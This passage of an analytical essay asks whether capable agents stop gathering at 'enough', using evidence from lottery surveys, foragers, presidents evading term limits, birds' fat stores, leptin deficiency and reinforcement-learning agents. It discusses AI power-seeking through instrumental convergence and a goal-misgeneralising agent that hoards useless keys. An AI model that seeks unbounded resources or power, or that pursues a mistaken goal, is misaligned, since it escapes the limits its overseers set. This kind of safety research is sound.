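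This weakens the default reading, because its most familiar examples are ordinary people with modest ambitions. Their restraint may mainly reflect how tiring human work is and how short human lives are. People who could easily take much more and still decline, as Craig Newmark did, are better evidence of satiation or scruples, but there are far fewer of them. The survey does support the default reading against one version of its rival. If natural selection had given people only a dislike of effort, most would have taken $100 billion when it was free.

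Those who chose the top prize tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power, success and independence. They were more common in countries where people accept inequality and put the group before the individual, such as Indonesia, where the share reached 39 percent. The University of Exeter's *Who wants to be a billionaire?*, a press release about the study, names China as an exception, because only 8 percent chose the top prize there even though people also accept inequality and put the group first. Neither a country's economic development nor a person's gender, class or education made a clear difference.

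The education result is a small piece of evidence against the idea that capability brings restraint, although education is a poor measure of capability.

People who wanted $100 billion were more likely than others to say they would use the money to address social problems. Instrumental convergence would lead us to expect this, since someone who wants to end poverty can always use another billion. But most of them still planned to spend the money on themselves, and they ranked helping others no higher among their values than other people did.

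This minority is consistent with the default reading, which is only that capable agents tend toward restraint. But even if AI systems were no greedier than people, perhaps one in five would take everything it was offered.

The people who would accept $100 billion from a lottery far outnumber the roughly 1 percent who, by Byrnes's estimate, don't care about norms for their own sake, so it is hard to explain them, on the contingency reading, as people who lack evolved restraint. Most of them would presumably not steal the money, so their scruples limit how they get money but not how much of it they want.

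How much people want seems to depend heavily on culture, since the answers varied widely among countries whose people have much the same brains. Approval Reward could explain this, but so could the default reading, if any capable agent would learn from the people around it how much is enough. The variation therefore favours neither reading.

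## What people do when outside limits weaken

Lottery winners have more money, but they still live among the same laws, rivals and neighbours. To find out how much human restraint depends on outside limits, we need cases in which those limits differ while human biology stays roughly the same. Two natural experiments come close. Foragers, herders and farmers differ in how easily a household can build up and keep wealth. Presidents nearing the end of their last legal term are required by law to leave office on a set date, and some have enough power to change that law.

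### How foragers keep one another equal

Many mobile foragers, who live by hunting and gathering and move camp often, share food widely and have no chief who can give orders. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that followers in these societies dominate their leaders, because they share a disapproval of hierarchy in general and of bossy leaders in particular. This is nearly the opposite of concluding that people are modest until farming gives them something to fight over.

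Boehm later wrote that humans are just as inclined to hierarchy as other apes. In his view, scholars missed this because they wanted to find human ancestors who were "just naturally equal". A forager band seems to have no hierarchy, but its members firmly control anyone who tries to rise above them.

Bands restrain domineering members with methods that range from mild to lethal. An outline of Boehm's work from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville lists cool greetings, gossip and ridicule, then open disobedience when a leader tries to give commands. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* adds shunning, exile and execution. Bands still have leaders, often successful people with forceful personalities, but the others expect them to be generous and modest. Boehm suggests that bullying may have been the first behaviour that humans labelled immoral.

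None of this requires anyone to dislike power. Suppose ten hunters each value being in charge at R and having to obey at −S, with equality worth 0. If each is equally likely to end up in charge, a hierarchy is worth

R/10 − 9S/10

to each of them. They all do better under equality unless being in charge is worth more than nine times what it costs to obey. Ten ambitious hunters could therefore agree to punish anyone who tries to take over, and each could still want to be the exception. The agreement would fail if one hunter became stronger than the other nine together.

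Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025) also stress self-interest in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*. They attribute the relative equality of such societies to several processes, including demand-sharing, in which people ask for part of what someone else has. People can also leave a camp they dislike, which makes it harder to dominate them.

An experiment with the Hadza, a people of Tanzania known for sharing food, tested whether this sharing comes from a desire for fairness. The researchers gave participants varying numbers of tokens that represented food and let them give or take. According to Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers*, participants rarely shared equally when they could keep more, and many took everything. Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2025), in *The 'I' in Egalitarianism*, conclude that the Hadza object to inequality mainly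 when they themselves have less.

Much of the sharing in a Hadza camp seems to depend on what other people demand. That is weak evidence about satiation, because someone who takes a handful of food tokens might still stop long before taking a warehouse full of them.

### Meat that spoils and cattle that breed

Foragers also have less to gain from hoarding. A hunter who kills a large animal can't eat it all before the meat spoils or carry much of it to the next camp. Once his family has eaten, the rest is worth little to him as food, but if he gives it away, others may feed him when his own hunt fails. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* notes that strong sharing norms help people manage the risk of relying on sparse, unpredictable food.

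Unlike meat, cattle stay alive until someone needs them, and they breed, so a herder can use a surplus to get a larger one. The same person might give away meat as a hunter and build up a herd as a herder, without any change in what he wants. We could easily mistake the hunter for someone who is naturally satisfied with enough, when a surplus is just useless to him in his situation.

Borgerhoff Mulder, Bowles and colleagues (2009), in *Intergenerational Wealth Transmission and the Dynamics of Inequality in Small-Scale Societies*, measured how wealth differs between ways of life. They compared 21 populations, some historical and some contemporary, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when every household has the same, to about 1, when one household has everything. For n households with average wealth x̄,

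G = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The sum adds up the gaps in wealth between every household i and every household j, so it counts each pair twice. Five households with 2, 3, 3, 5 and 7 cows have a Gini coefficient of 0.24. If the same 20 cows belong to them in lots of 1, 1, 2, 5 and 11, the coefficient is 0.48. These examples are close to the lowest and highest averages that Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues found:

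| Way of life | Gini coefficient | Importance of material wealth | Transmission of material wealth (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Horticulturalists | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Herders | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Farmers | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Horticulturalists grow crops, typically without ploughs, and labour limits their harvest more than land does. They were about as equal as the foragers, so growing food is not enough to produce large inequalities. Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues suggest that ownership of land and livestock matters more. Some foragers fit this explanation too. Where families could defend a rich fishing site and pass it to their children, substantial differences in wealth appeared without farming. Archaeologists have found signs of inequality, including slavery, on the Pacific Northwest coast of North America.

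The forager figure of 0.25 is very weak evidence of how much mobile foragers own. Wealth in this study includes property, embodied wealth such as strength, skill and body weight, and relational wealth such as partners who share food. The Gini coefficients in the table are averages of all three kinds, weighted by how important anthropologists who knew each population thought each kind was. For foragers, property gets only 15 percent of the weight, and people can't hoard strength as they can property. The only property the researchers measured among foragers was housing and boat shares at Lamalera, a settled fishing community in Indonesia.

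A Gini coefficient is also only indirect evidence of what anyone wants. If every household doubled its herd, the coefficient would stay the same. It would be 0 whether everyone hoarded equally or nobody owned anything.

Inequality can even grow without any difference in wants. Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues explain their results with a model in which a household's wealth depends on its parents' wealth, the average wealth of the population, and luck. The number β measures how strongly wealth passes from parents to children. If β is 0.67, a household whose parents were 10 percent richer than average will itself tend to be a little under 7 percent richer than average. In the long run, inequality, measured as the variance of the logarithm of wealth, settles at

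σ² / (1 − β²)

where σ² is the variance that luck adds in each generation. The model has no term for greed or contentment. With the same luck, the herders' β for material wealth produces about 76 percent more variance than the foragers' β, because a good or bad year for one generation still affects its grandchildren. So the gap between foragers and herders could come largely from inheritance, with equally moderate people on both sides.

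Customs can also reduce inequality where wealth is easy to store. Among the Tandroy, cattle herders in Madagascar, lavish funeral feasts redistribute the wealth of the elite. Herders and farmers pass on more wealth than foragers and horticulturalists do. Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues attributed 45 percent of this difference to technology, mainly the greater importance of material wealth, and 55 percent to institutions.

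This evidence could give the default reading some support. People in many places have invented ways to stop anyone from taking too much, and the calculation about the ten hunters suggests that other capable agents of roughly equal strength might do the same. The argument is plausible, but the restraint it describes depends on the group, so it offers no reassurance about an agent stronger than everyone who might want to hold it back.

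On the contingency reading, human restraint may have come from life in forager bands. If bands exiled or killed bullies for many generations, selection would have favoured people who controlled themselves before others had to, perhaps through an inner source of norm-following such as Approval Reward. AI systems have not gone through this selection. But this account depends on how equal early human groups were, which researchers dispute. The resulting restraint also seems limited, since chiefs and kings commonly appeared when bands joined into societies of hundreds or thousands, too large for everyone to decide things together.

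### Presidents at the end of their terms

A term limit is an unusually clear outside limit because anyone can work out when a president has to leave. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, studied what presidents did as that date approached. They covered almost every country with presidential term limits at any point after 2000 and found 234 cases, in 106 countries, in which a president's last permitted term expired by August 2018.

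An attempt to stay in office counted if someone took a formal step, such as proposing a constitutional amendment or going to court. Informal efforts also counted if the president took concrete steps and the proposal caused serious unrest. By this standard there were 60 attempts, and 40 succeeded. Six of the 60 were meant to benefit a past or future president instead of the one in office.

According to the abstract of *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, about a third of the presidents studied tried to evade their term limits, although 60 out of 234 is closer to a quarter. Outside the world's strongest democracies, about half tried.

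None of these presidents simply ignored the constitution. In forty of the attempts, they tried to amend it. In the others, presidents or their supporters introduced a new constitution and claimed that the term count started again, asked judges to reinterpret the limit, delayed elections, or looked for a successor they could control, as Vladimir Putin did with Dmitry Medvedev.

Versteeg and colleagues attribute this to practical concerns rather than respect for the law. A president who stays on illegally commits a visible breach that his opponents can rally against. China's government routinely violates the free-speech clause of its constitution without amending it, yet in 2018 it amended the constitution to abolish the presidential term limit. The legislature approved the change by 2,958 votes to two. The study leaves this case out because Xi Jinping's second term ran until 2023, when he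 began a third.

Fifteen of the 20 failures were attempts to amend the constitution, and 12 of those failed because of resistance the president had not expected. In Paraguay, President Horacio Cartes had solid majorities in both chambers and the support of two opposition leaders who also wanted to run again. The Senate approved his amendment in 2017, but protesters set fire to part of the Congress building, and Cartes announced in a letter to the archbishop of Asunción that he would not run. Colombia's constitutional court was the only court to block an attempt, and courts elsewhere helped in about 30 percent of the successful ones.

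So a third of the people who tried to extend their time in office stopped because others made them. Those who succeeded often sought another extension. Colombia's Álvaro Uribe won the right to a second term and then tried for a third, which the court blocked. Tajikistan's Emomali Rahmon held a referendum in 2003 that allowed him two more seven-year terms, and another in 2016 that removed the limit. Uganda abolished its term limits in 2005, and in 2017 President Yoweri Museveni had the legislature remove an age limit that would have barred him from the next election.

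These men may not have wanted power for its own sake. Versteeg and colleagues cite research finding that leaders are more likely to step down if they expect good treatment afterwards. A president who fears prison or exile has a reason to stay even if he doesn't enjoy the job. He wants power as a means of protecting himself, which instrumental convergence would lead us to expect.

### Why most presidents left

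On 174 of the 234 occasions, the president made no serious attempt to stay in office. Not all of these cases show inner restraint. Jerry Rawlings, a former president of Ghana, admitted that he had wanted to stay but did not try because he knew he would fail. The study rightly records no attempt, so it counts him with presidents who were glad to leave.

Versteeg and colleagues think that many presidents weigh their chances before trying to extend their time in office. An amendment takes time and political favours, and a public failure can damage a president's reputation, so those who expect to lose are unlikely to try. All 16 attempts to abolish term limits through amendment succeeded, while 11 of the 15 attempts to add a single term failed. Versteeg and colleagues suggest that powerful presidents ask for unlimited terms and weaker ones ask for less. If this is right, a president who asks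 for one more term may be no more moderate than one who asks for unlimited terms.

Presidents who could have stayed and chose to leave would be the best evidence of inner restraint. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil is a possible example. He rejected his supporters' proposal for an amendment that would have let him run for a third term. But Brazil allows former presidents to return after a break, and he won the office again in 2022. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that even would-be authoritarians are more likely to obey a temporary limit than a permanent one, because they can hope to come back. Their compliance therefore need not mean that they have had enough.

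Presidents are also far from a random sample of humanity. People content with a quiet life rarely run for president, and people with few scruples may be better at winning. If the only people who would try to evade a term limit were the 1 percent who, by Byrnes's estimate, don't care about norms for their own sake, they would have to be about 33 times as likely as everyone else to become president to make up a quarter of presidents. To make up half, they would have to be 99 times as likely.

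Many people with ordinary scruples would probably stay in power if they legally could and their supporters asked them to. This is a simpler explanation than strong political selection, though politics may select that strongly in some countries. In Rwanda, 3.6 million people signed petitions for a change that would let Paul Kagame run again, and he presented his decision as reluctant acceptance of their request. Some of the signatures may have been insincere, since the government was authoritarian. Still, a president whose admirers want him to stay could feel that leaving would let them down, and his desire for approval would then encourage him to keep power.

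Selection also can't easily explain why attempts were so much rarer in the strongest democracies. Presidents there are ambitious too, and leaders who first came to power through democratic elections made 46 of the 60 attempts, so the difference must depend largely on the countries. In a strong democracy, outside limits make a president who tries to stay more likely to fail. He has also spent his career among people who think presidents should leave, and that belief may have become part of his conscience. The study can't separate these two influences, because the countries with the strongest limits are probably also the ones where politicians have most fully absorbed the norm.

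Most presidents leave office, including many clever and ambitious ones, and only a minority test the limit even where it is weak. This could support the default reading, but that minority is large, at about half, and some of the others, such as Rawlings, wanted to stay. Presidents are the closest human examples of capable agents with a real chance of great power, and their behaviour gives little reason to expect that an agent with weaker rivals would stop by itself.

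Presidents' behaviour doesn't show that AI systems will seek power, because part of a president's appetite for office may come from natural selection. Boehm's comparison of humans with other apes suggests that the human drive for dominance is very old. But a machine without that drive could still seek power as a means to another goal, as a president who fears prison does to stay free.

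## Why animals stop gathering, and what happens when the mechanism fails

Foragers, herders and presidents all inherited much the same brain, so comparing them can't show whether natural selection shaped it to limit acquisition. Animals are more useful because their ancestors faced different dangers, and a danger sometimes disappears and returns while biologists are keeping records. If restraint comes from selection, animals should stop gathering at about the point where taking more used to leave their ancestors with fewer offspring.

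### Why a small bird doesn't eat all it can

Biologists have studied this question closely in small birds that fatten for the winter. Theory, field records and experiments indicate that great tits carry the best amount of fat for their circumstances instead of the most they could, according to Gosler's *Strategy and constraint in the winter fattening response to temperature*. They do so even though winter days are short, seeds and insects are scarce, and keeping warm at night takes a lot of energy. *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae* explains that a small animal has a large surface for its volume, so a 15-gram tit burns much more energy per gram on a winter night than a 150-gram bird of the crow family.

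Fat has drawbacks as well as benefits. A bird has to look for food where predators hunt, and a heavier bird may be slower to escape. McNamara, Houston and Higginson (2015), in *Costs of Foraging Predispose Animals to Obesity-Related Mortality*, model an animal that keeps its fat at some level x. Its death rate is

A(x) = ρ/x + αμ(1 + φx) + κx³

The first term is the risk of starvation, which falls as fat increases, and ρ is how often food runs out. The second is predation, where α is the share of its time the animal spends foraging, μ is the number of predators, and φ is how much each unit of fat adds to the danger. The third is illness caused by fat, and κ sets how severe it is.

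The animal has to find as much energy as it burns. Suppose it burns 1 unit of energy per unit of time at rest and 3 while foraging, and finds 10 while foraging. Its income, 10α, equals its spending, 3α + (1 − α), when α is 1/8. With the other values that McNamara and colleagues use as an illustration (ρ = 0.0001, μ = 0.005, φ = 2, κ = 0.01), the number of deaths per 10,000 animals in each unit of time is:

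| Fat, x | Starvation | Predation | Illness from fat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 0.1 | 17.6 |
| 0.2 | 5.0 | 8.8 | 0.8 | 14.6 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 2.7 | 16.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 27.0 |

The safest level of fat is about 0.20. At that level, another 0.01 of fat would prevent about 0.25 deaths from starvation and cause about 0.25 deaths from predation and illness combined, so the animal gains nothing by storing more or less. The safest level falls to 0.17 if the number of predators doubles, or to 0.16 if food runs out half as often.

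Birds that stopped eating too early starved more often, and birds that stopped too late were easier for predators to catch. Selection could therefore favour an appetite that fades at about the right level, even if the bird knows nothing about these risks. A bird that inherits this appetite leaves the last seeds because it no longer wants them, like the angler with the full freezer.

### Brakes set for another world

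The model also predicts that animals should store much more fat than usual during a brief glut, when food is so plentiful that they can fatten quickly and safely. They can then rest out of danger and live off their fat. McNamara and colleagues show that an animal should keep eating until its death rate at rest equals its normal death rate. In the example, that happens at a fat level of about 0.50, two and a half times the usual level. Doubling the number of predators raises this level to 0.60, because a long rest is worth more when foraging is more dangerous.

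Pets and many modern people always have plenty of food. If they still follow the rule that suited their ancestors, they will stay at 0.50 and die from the effects of fat at nearly the same rate as their ancestors died from all causes. They do stop, but at a level that suited ancestors who had to hide from predators. An animal that had evolved without predators would have stopped at 0.24. Similarly, the AI system that learned to collect shields kept collecting them when there were no monsters.

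Making a surplus less harmful doesn't necessarily reduce deaths from it. If we halve κ, so that each level of fat does half as much damage, the animal stores 0.63 instead of 0.50 and dies of fat-related illness at almost the same rate.

McNamara and colleagues describe their model as conceptual and acknowledge a difficulty in applying it to people. Hunter-gatherers rarely become obese, so it is hard to see how selection could have tuned human behavior at weights that almost nobody reached. Other theories explain obesity with famine instead of predators. But the model does explain why overweight people usually don't gain weight forever. They tend to settle at a high weight and return to it after dieting.

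### When selection favours taking more

The ecologist Thomas Schoener distinguished animals that maximise energy from animals that minimise feeding time. An energy maximiser leaves more offspring the more it eats, as a female might if she can turn extra food into extra eggs. A time minimiser needs a certain amount of food and does better by getting it quickly, because it can use the time saved to hide, guard its young or look for mates.

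We can tell a time minimiser from an energy maximiser by making food easier to find. Suppose an animal needs 100 calories a day and usually takes five hours to find them. If food becomes twice as plentiful, a time minimiser stops after two and a half hours, while an energy maximiser still feeds for five hours and gets 200 calories. The people who earned chocolates by listening to noise behaved more like energy maximisers, since those who earned more per minute listened for about as long as the others.

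An animal can switch from one to the other during its life. McNamara and colleagues note that many mammals put on weight when food is abundant and then eat little during the breeding season, when time is worth more to them than food.

Selection can also favour large stores if the animal doesn't have to carry them. The tit family includes species that hide food for later and species that don't, although all of them are small birds that face much the same problem in winter. A seed behind a piece of bark doesn't slow a bird down. Storing it is worthwhile when

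chance of needing it × chance of finding it again × value when needed > cost of storing it

Suppose hiding a seed takes 1 unit of effort, the seed would be worth 20 units in a hard spell, and the bird has a 10 percent chance of needing it. If the seed has an 80 percent chance of still being there, hiding it is worth 1.6 units, so the bird should do it. If theft reduces that chance to 30 percent, hiding it is worth only 0.6 units, so the bird shouldn't. Even a successful hoarder should eventually stop, because it is less likely to need each extra seed. But by then it can have stored far more food than it could carry as fat.

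### Great tits and sparrowhawks

In the 1960s, pesticides killed a large proportion of Britain's sparrowhawks, which are among the main predators of great tits. The hawks recovered after the government restricted the chemicals. Gosler, Greenwood and Perrins (1995), in *Predation risk and the cost of being fat*, examined the weights of British great tits since 1950 and found that the birds became lighter in each region as the hawks returned there.

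Gosler and colleagues concluded that individual tits had adjusted their weight, after ruling out the possibility that average weight fell because hawks ate the fattest tits first.

Other species show a similar pattern. *Winter body mass and over-ocean flocking as components of danger management* cites studies that link falling winter fat in shorebirds and forest birds to the recovery of birds of prey. Macleod, Barnett and colleagues (2006), in *Mass-dependent predation risk as a mechanism for house sparrow declines?*, found that house sparrows did not carry enough fat to minimise their risk of starving. They seemed to accept some extra risk of starvation in return for protection against predators.

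A much larger study found only a small effect of hawks. Furness and Robinson (2018), in *Long‐term declines in winter body mass of tits throughout Britain and Ireland*, analysed 932,722 captures of great tits, blue tits and coal tits between 1965 and 2017. All three species became lighter in winter. Great tits lost about 0.02 grams a year, or roughly a gram over the whole period, from an average of less than 19 grams. Part of this apparent decline arose because volunteers had begun to catch birds earlier in the day, when the birds had eaten less.

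Furness and Robinson then measured how weight varied with temperature and the number of hawks. In a typical winter around 2000, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of sparrowhawks went with a fall in weight of only 0.004 standard deviations. The same increase in temperature went with a fall of 0.09, more than 20 times as large. Hawks had a stronger effect in warm winters, as the theory predicts, because a light bird is then less likely to starve.

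This result is weaker than Gosler and colleagues' work would suggest, but the analysis doesn't closely replicate theirs. The hawk data began in December 1974, so this part of the analysis missed the years when hawks were scarcest. It also used national hawk figures, whereas a tit responds to the hawks in its own wood.

The tits also kept getting lighter after hawk numbers levelled off in the 1990s, and warmer winters did not fully explain this. Furness and Robinson suggest that people were putting out more food in their gardens. Birds with a reliable food supply need less fat, so they may store less. If they are right, plentiful food has made British tits lighter even though it has made many pets fatter, perhaps because the tits still have to watch for hawks.

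Experiments have given mixed results. Broggi and Nilsson (2023), in *Individual response in body mass and basal metabolism*, frightened 56 captive great tits for about a week with a cardboard falcon, a stuffed sparrowhawk, recorded alarm calls and people who chased them. For another week, they gave the same birds half their usual food, and then a quarter. Neither treatment changed the birds' weight, although the birds burned about 7 percent less energy at rest when they were underfed. This result does not support the theory, but a week of alarms may not affect birds the way years among more hawks would, and the birds may have reacted differently to different predators.

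*Too important to tamper with* (Walters, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) questions whether fat makes birds easier to catch at all. The researchers exposed 80 cowbirds to recorded predator calls and stuffed hawks. The birds' weight and fat changed, but their flying ability did not. In a second experiment, birds that lost more than 10 percent of their weight flew no better than before, and only females that had gained a lot of weight flew poorly. Walters and colleagues also point out that many earlier studies found that frightened birds gained weight.

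Gaining fat could still be dangerous because the bird has to spend time in the open to get it. McNamara and colleagues' argument about gluts requires only that foraging be more dangerous than resting. The link between hawks and lighter tits is therefore plausible and has some support from other species, but its size and cause are uncertain.

### A limit that moves with the danger

The evidence from birds fits the contingency reading fairly well. Tits that must carry their reserves keep them small, some of their relatives hide large stores, and how much fat birds carry in winter seems to depend on predators. If restraint came from capability alone, we would not expect it to depend so much on predators or on where an animal keeps its food.

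The finding that individual tits adjusted complicates this argument. If the population had become lighter because heavy birds left fewer offspring, it would have been a direct case of selection changing a limit. Instead, the same kind of bird ate less when hawks were around. (Furness and Robinson think that selection was changing the birds' bodies at the same time, because their wings became shorter and wing length is partly inherited.)

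The tits may have adjusted because they inherited a rule for carrying less fat in dangerous places. Selection would have supplied the rule, and the hawks would only have determined how it applied. This favours the contingency reading, because an agent without the tits' history would not have the rule.

A defender of the default reading could answer that a capable planner who wanted to live would do the same without any special rule, by weighing the danger of being caught by hawks against the danger of starving. That is probably true, but it means this restraint depends on how dangerous gathering is, and the planner would stop later if the hawks disappeared.

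Tits are also not very capable planners, so they can't show whether intelligence would produce limits without selection. An animal whose limit failed while its intelligence stayed the same would help answer that, and a few human patients come close.

### Children who never feel full

Fat cells release leptin, a hormone that reduces hunger, so people with more fat normally have more leptin in their blood. In extremely rare cases, a person inherits two faulty copies of the leptin gene. Doctors had reported fewer than 50 cases when *Severe Early Onset Obesity due to a Novel Missense Mutation* described an infant in northwest India with the condition.

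People without working leptin are intensely hungry from early childhood and find food highly rewarding. *Hypothalamic obesity* reports that fat makes up 55 to 60 percent of their body weight. Researchers have found no measurable difference in how much energy these people burn overall, so overeating seems to be the main cause of their obesity, although their bodies may also be worse at burning fat.

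We can represent the missing mechanism as a set point, a target level that a system tries to hold. In a very simple version,

fat gained per day = k × (target − signal)

In a healthy person, the signal matches the amount of fat stored. Suppose the target is 15 kilograms and k is 0.001. At 15 kilograms the person gains no fat, and above that they lose it. Without leptin the signal is always zero, so the person gains 0.015 kilograms a day, or about 5.5 kilograms a year, whether they have 15 kilograms of fat or 50. In reality, a heavier body burns more energy, so the gain would slow even without a drop in appetite.

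Doctors can replace the hormone. According to *Management of Childhood Obesity*, patients injected with manufactured leptin become much less preoccupied with food, eat less and lose weight, mainly as fat. *Severe Early-Onset Obesity Due to Bioinactive Leptin Caused by a p.N103K Mutation* describes a nine-year-old girl and her six-year-old brother who had plenty of leptin in their blood, but in a form that did not work. Injections of working leptin quickly improved their eating and reduced their weight.

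The response to treatment is good evidence that intelligence alone does not make people stop eating. These children could stop only after the leptin injections, which did not teach them reasons for moderation or train their self-control. Whatever ability to plan they had was already there before treatment. Because this compares the same child before and after, it doesn't depend on how the child would score on an intelligence test, though it would be stronger evidence in an adult, since a six-year-old has limited ability to plan.

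Patients with leptin deficiency have not responded to weight-loss programmes or psychotherapy. This is weaker evidence, because such programmes often fail people with normal leptin too. Children with faults in MC4R, another gene in the same system, lost weight at first in one programme of exercise and counselling but had trouble keeping it off. Their deliberate effort could partly make up for the missing control on appetite, but not for long.

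Leptin deficiency changes what people want more than how well they control themselves. A starving person who eats everything on the table is acting sensibly, and children without leptin feel much as if they were starving. The condition is consistent with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, since the same ability to plan can go with a modest appetite or an enormous one. It also shows that satiation can depend on a single hormone, and that the rest of the mind does not produce satiation without it.

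### Collecting after brain damage

Brain damage can make people collect things they never used to. *Diogenes syndrome in dementia* reports that some patients began to hoard after damage to blood vessels injured the medial prefrontal cortex or both sides of the orbitofrontal cortex, regions behind the forehead and above the eyes. In 2005, the neuroscientists Steven Anderson, Hanna Damasio and Antonio Damasio also linked frontal damage to abnormal collecting.

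Experiments on mice suggest that the medial prefrontal cortex directly affects hoarding. In *Glutamatergic neurons and GABAergic neurons of medial prefrontal cortex control hoarding-like behavior*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied neurons that excite other neurons and neurons that quiet them. Mice hoarded faster when the excitatory neurons became more active and the quieting neurons became less active. Hoarding can therefore increase without brain damage, through a change in the balance of activity.

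*A unique increase in prefrontal gray matter volume in hoarding disorder* found more grey matter in the prefrontal cortex in people with hoarding disorder than in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. This complicates the idea that the region contains a brake on acquisition and that damage removes it. Hoarding disorder usually begins early in life, without an injury, and may have different causes from hoarding that follows brain damage. Its main feature is distress at throwing things away, so someone with the disorder may fill a house with old newspapers without having any great desire for more.

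These cases are also less clear than leptin deficiency because damage to the prefrontal cortex can affect planning. Researchers have connected the frontmost part of the region with doing several things at once, remembering intentions and choosing subgoals. A patient might accumulate possessions because they keep putting off sorting them. In that case they would have lost some capability along with their restraint, as someone who thinks the two go together would predict.

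A normal IQ would not settle the matter either, because frontal damage can leave people with good test scores but make them much worse at managing their lives. The best evidence would come from a patient who still planned well in everyday life, knew that the collecting was causing trouble, and kept collecting anyway.

### What a broken brake can prove

If a person loses restraint but keeps their other abilities, then capability is not always enough to make an agent stop. Leptin deficiency provides fairly convincing evidence of this for food, and brain damage provides less convincing evidence for possessions. Neither shows that evolution is the only possible source of restraint. A mind made in another way might have its own means of stopping, and an engineer could deliberately build a set point into a machine.

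How strongly the evidence counts against the default reading depends on which version of that reading we test. Suppose, for illustration, that human restraint would depend on parts that can fail separately with probability 0.9 under the contingency reading, but only 0.2 if restraint comes from capability itself. If we started with even odds between these two views, the evidence would reduce the probability of the second to about 18 percent. A weaker version of the default reading holds that most ways of building a capable agent also produce some separate brake. If the corresponding probability under this version were 0.6, the same evidence would reduce the version's probability only from 50 to 40 percent.

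A defender of the weaker version still has to explain what would make an agent stop gathering if it has no body to protect and no hormone to signal that its stores are full. It might learn a limit from human examples, or its developers might supply one. For natural selection to favor a limit, the limit had to benefit the animal, and for tits the benefit was probably avoiding the danger of gathering and carrying too much.

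### From food to money and power

Limits on eating are weaker evidence about wealth than they might seem. Body fat weighs an animal down and eventually makes it ill, so there is an obvious reason for selection to have limited it. Money in a bank does neither, and is more like a seed hidden in bark. Animals that can store food that way may gather far more than they could carry. If selection had given people a general tendency to store whatever keeps safely, they would limit how much they eat but keep accumulating money.

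Satiation for food also seems to work separately from other desires. Leptin treatment reduces a patient's preoccupation with food, but we have no reason to think that untreated patients crave money or political office, or that injections would make an ambitious person content with less. Bank accounts are too recent for natural selection to have shaped a limit specific to them. If people stop at $10 million because they have enough, that limit must come from something broader than hunger, such as what they need for the life they want or what they have learned from others.

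Abnormal collecting resembles accumulating wealth in that possessions can be stored and sold, but people who hoard often fill their homes with things that are of little use to them. This is almost the opposite of instrumental convergence, in which an agent such as Omohundro's chess robot acquires resources because they help it achieve its goal.

Power is easier to fit to the foraging model. If forager bands exiled or killed people who tried to dominate them, that danger could have limited ambition in the way that hawks limit fat in tits. A little influence would have helped a person's family, and too much would have made enemies, so selection could have favoured people who stopped somewhere in between. Biologists can test the idea in tits by weighing them before and after the hawks return. Nobody has a comparable record of human ambition from before and after bands began to punish bullies,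 so the case for an evolved limit on power is much weaker than the case for one on fat.

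## Agents trained from scratch

Some AI systems learn by reinforcement alone, so if one stops at enough, neither evolution nor imitation of people can explain it. Researchers control everything these systems experience, so they can check whether taking too much ever lowered their reward.

### What the training objective leaves open

Reinforcement learning usually looks for the policy π with the highest expected discounted reward:

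J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

rₜ is the reward at step t, and E is the average over the situations that come up in training. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less.

This formula has no term for having too much, so a surplus lowers J only if gathering it reduces or delays some reward. Suppose γ is 0.999 and the agent is about to earn a reward of 1. Spending 20 steps picking up something useless first lowers the reward's discounted value by about 2 percent, to 0.999²⁰, or about 0.98. Training can therefore discourage the detour only weakly, and only if such detours are possible during training. If a surplus never arises, or arises without reducing or delaying any reward, a policy that stops at enough and a policy that never stops have the same J.

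Even when surpluses arise, they may be too rare to affect what an agent learns. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose the total reward in any situation lies between 0 and 1, and the goal the designers intended can be told apart from some substitute in only a share α of training situations. An agent that pursues the substitute loses at most 1 in each of those situations and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is at most α. If training gets only within ε of the best possible score, it may therefore settle on the substitute whenever α is no bigger than ε. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Which goal an agent learns also depends on what its network can learn easily.

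In goal misgeneralisation, an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines it formally and points out that two goals may produce the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour outside it. "Gather what you can use" and "gather everything" could be two such goals.

### An agent that took every key

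Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested almost exactly this pair. They adapted a video game in which the agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. The agent picks up a key by reaching it and opens a chest by reaching it while holding a key. Opening a chest uses up the key and is the only way to earn a reward.

Langosco and colleagues trained a network for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes that had twice as many chests as keys. Every key could open a chest, so an agent that took every key did just as well as one that took only the keys it could use. The researchers then put the network in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless.

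The agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. This delayed its reward and gained it nothing. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen, while chests stayed shut. Langosco and colleagues don't report how often the agent collected too much. They suggest that it learned to pursue keys partly because picking up keys happens more often than opening chests, and so is an easier goal to learn.

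This is hard to explain on the default reading, because stopping should have been easy. The agent would have given up nothing it could use, and it would have finished sooner. But training biased the experiment as a test of whether restraint appears by itself. Keys were never rewarded directly, but every key had led to a reward, so the agent had good reason to go after keys and had never had too many.

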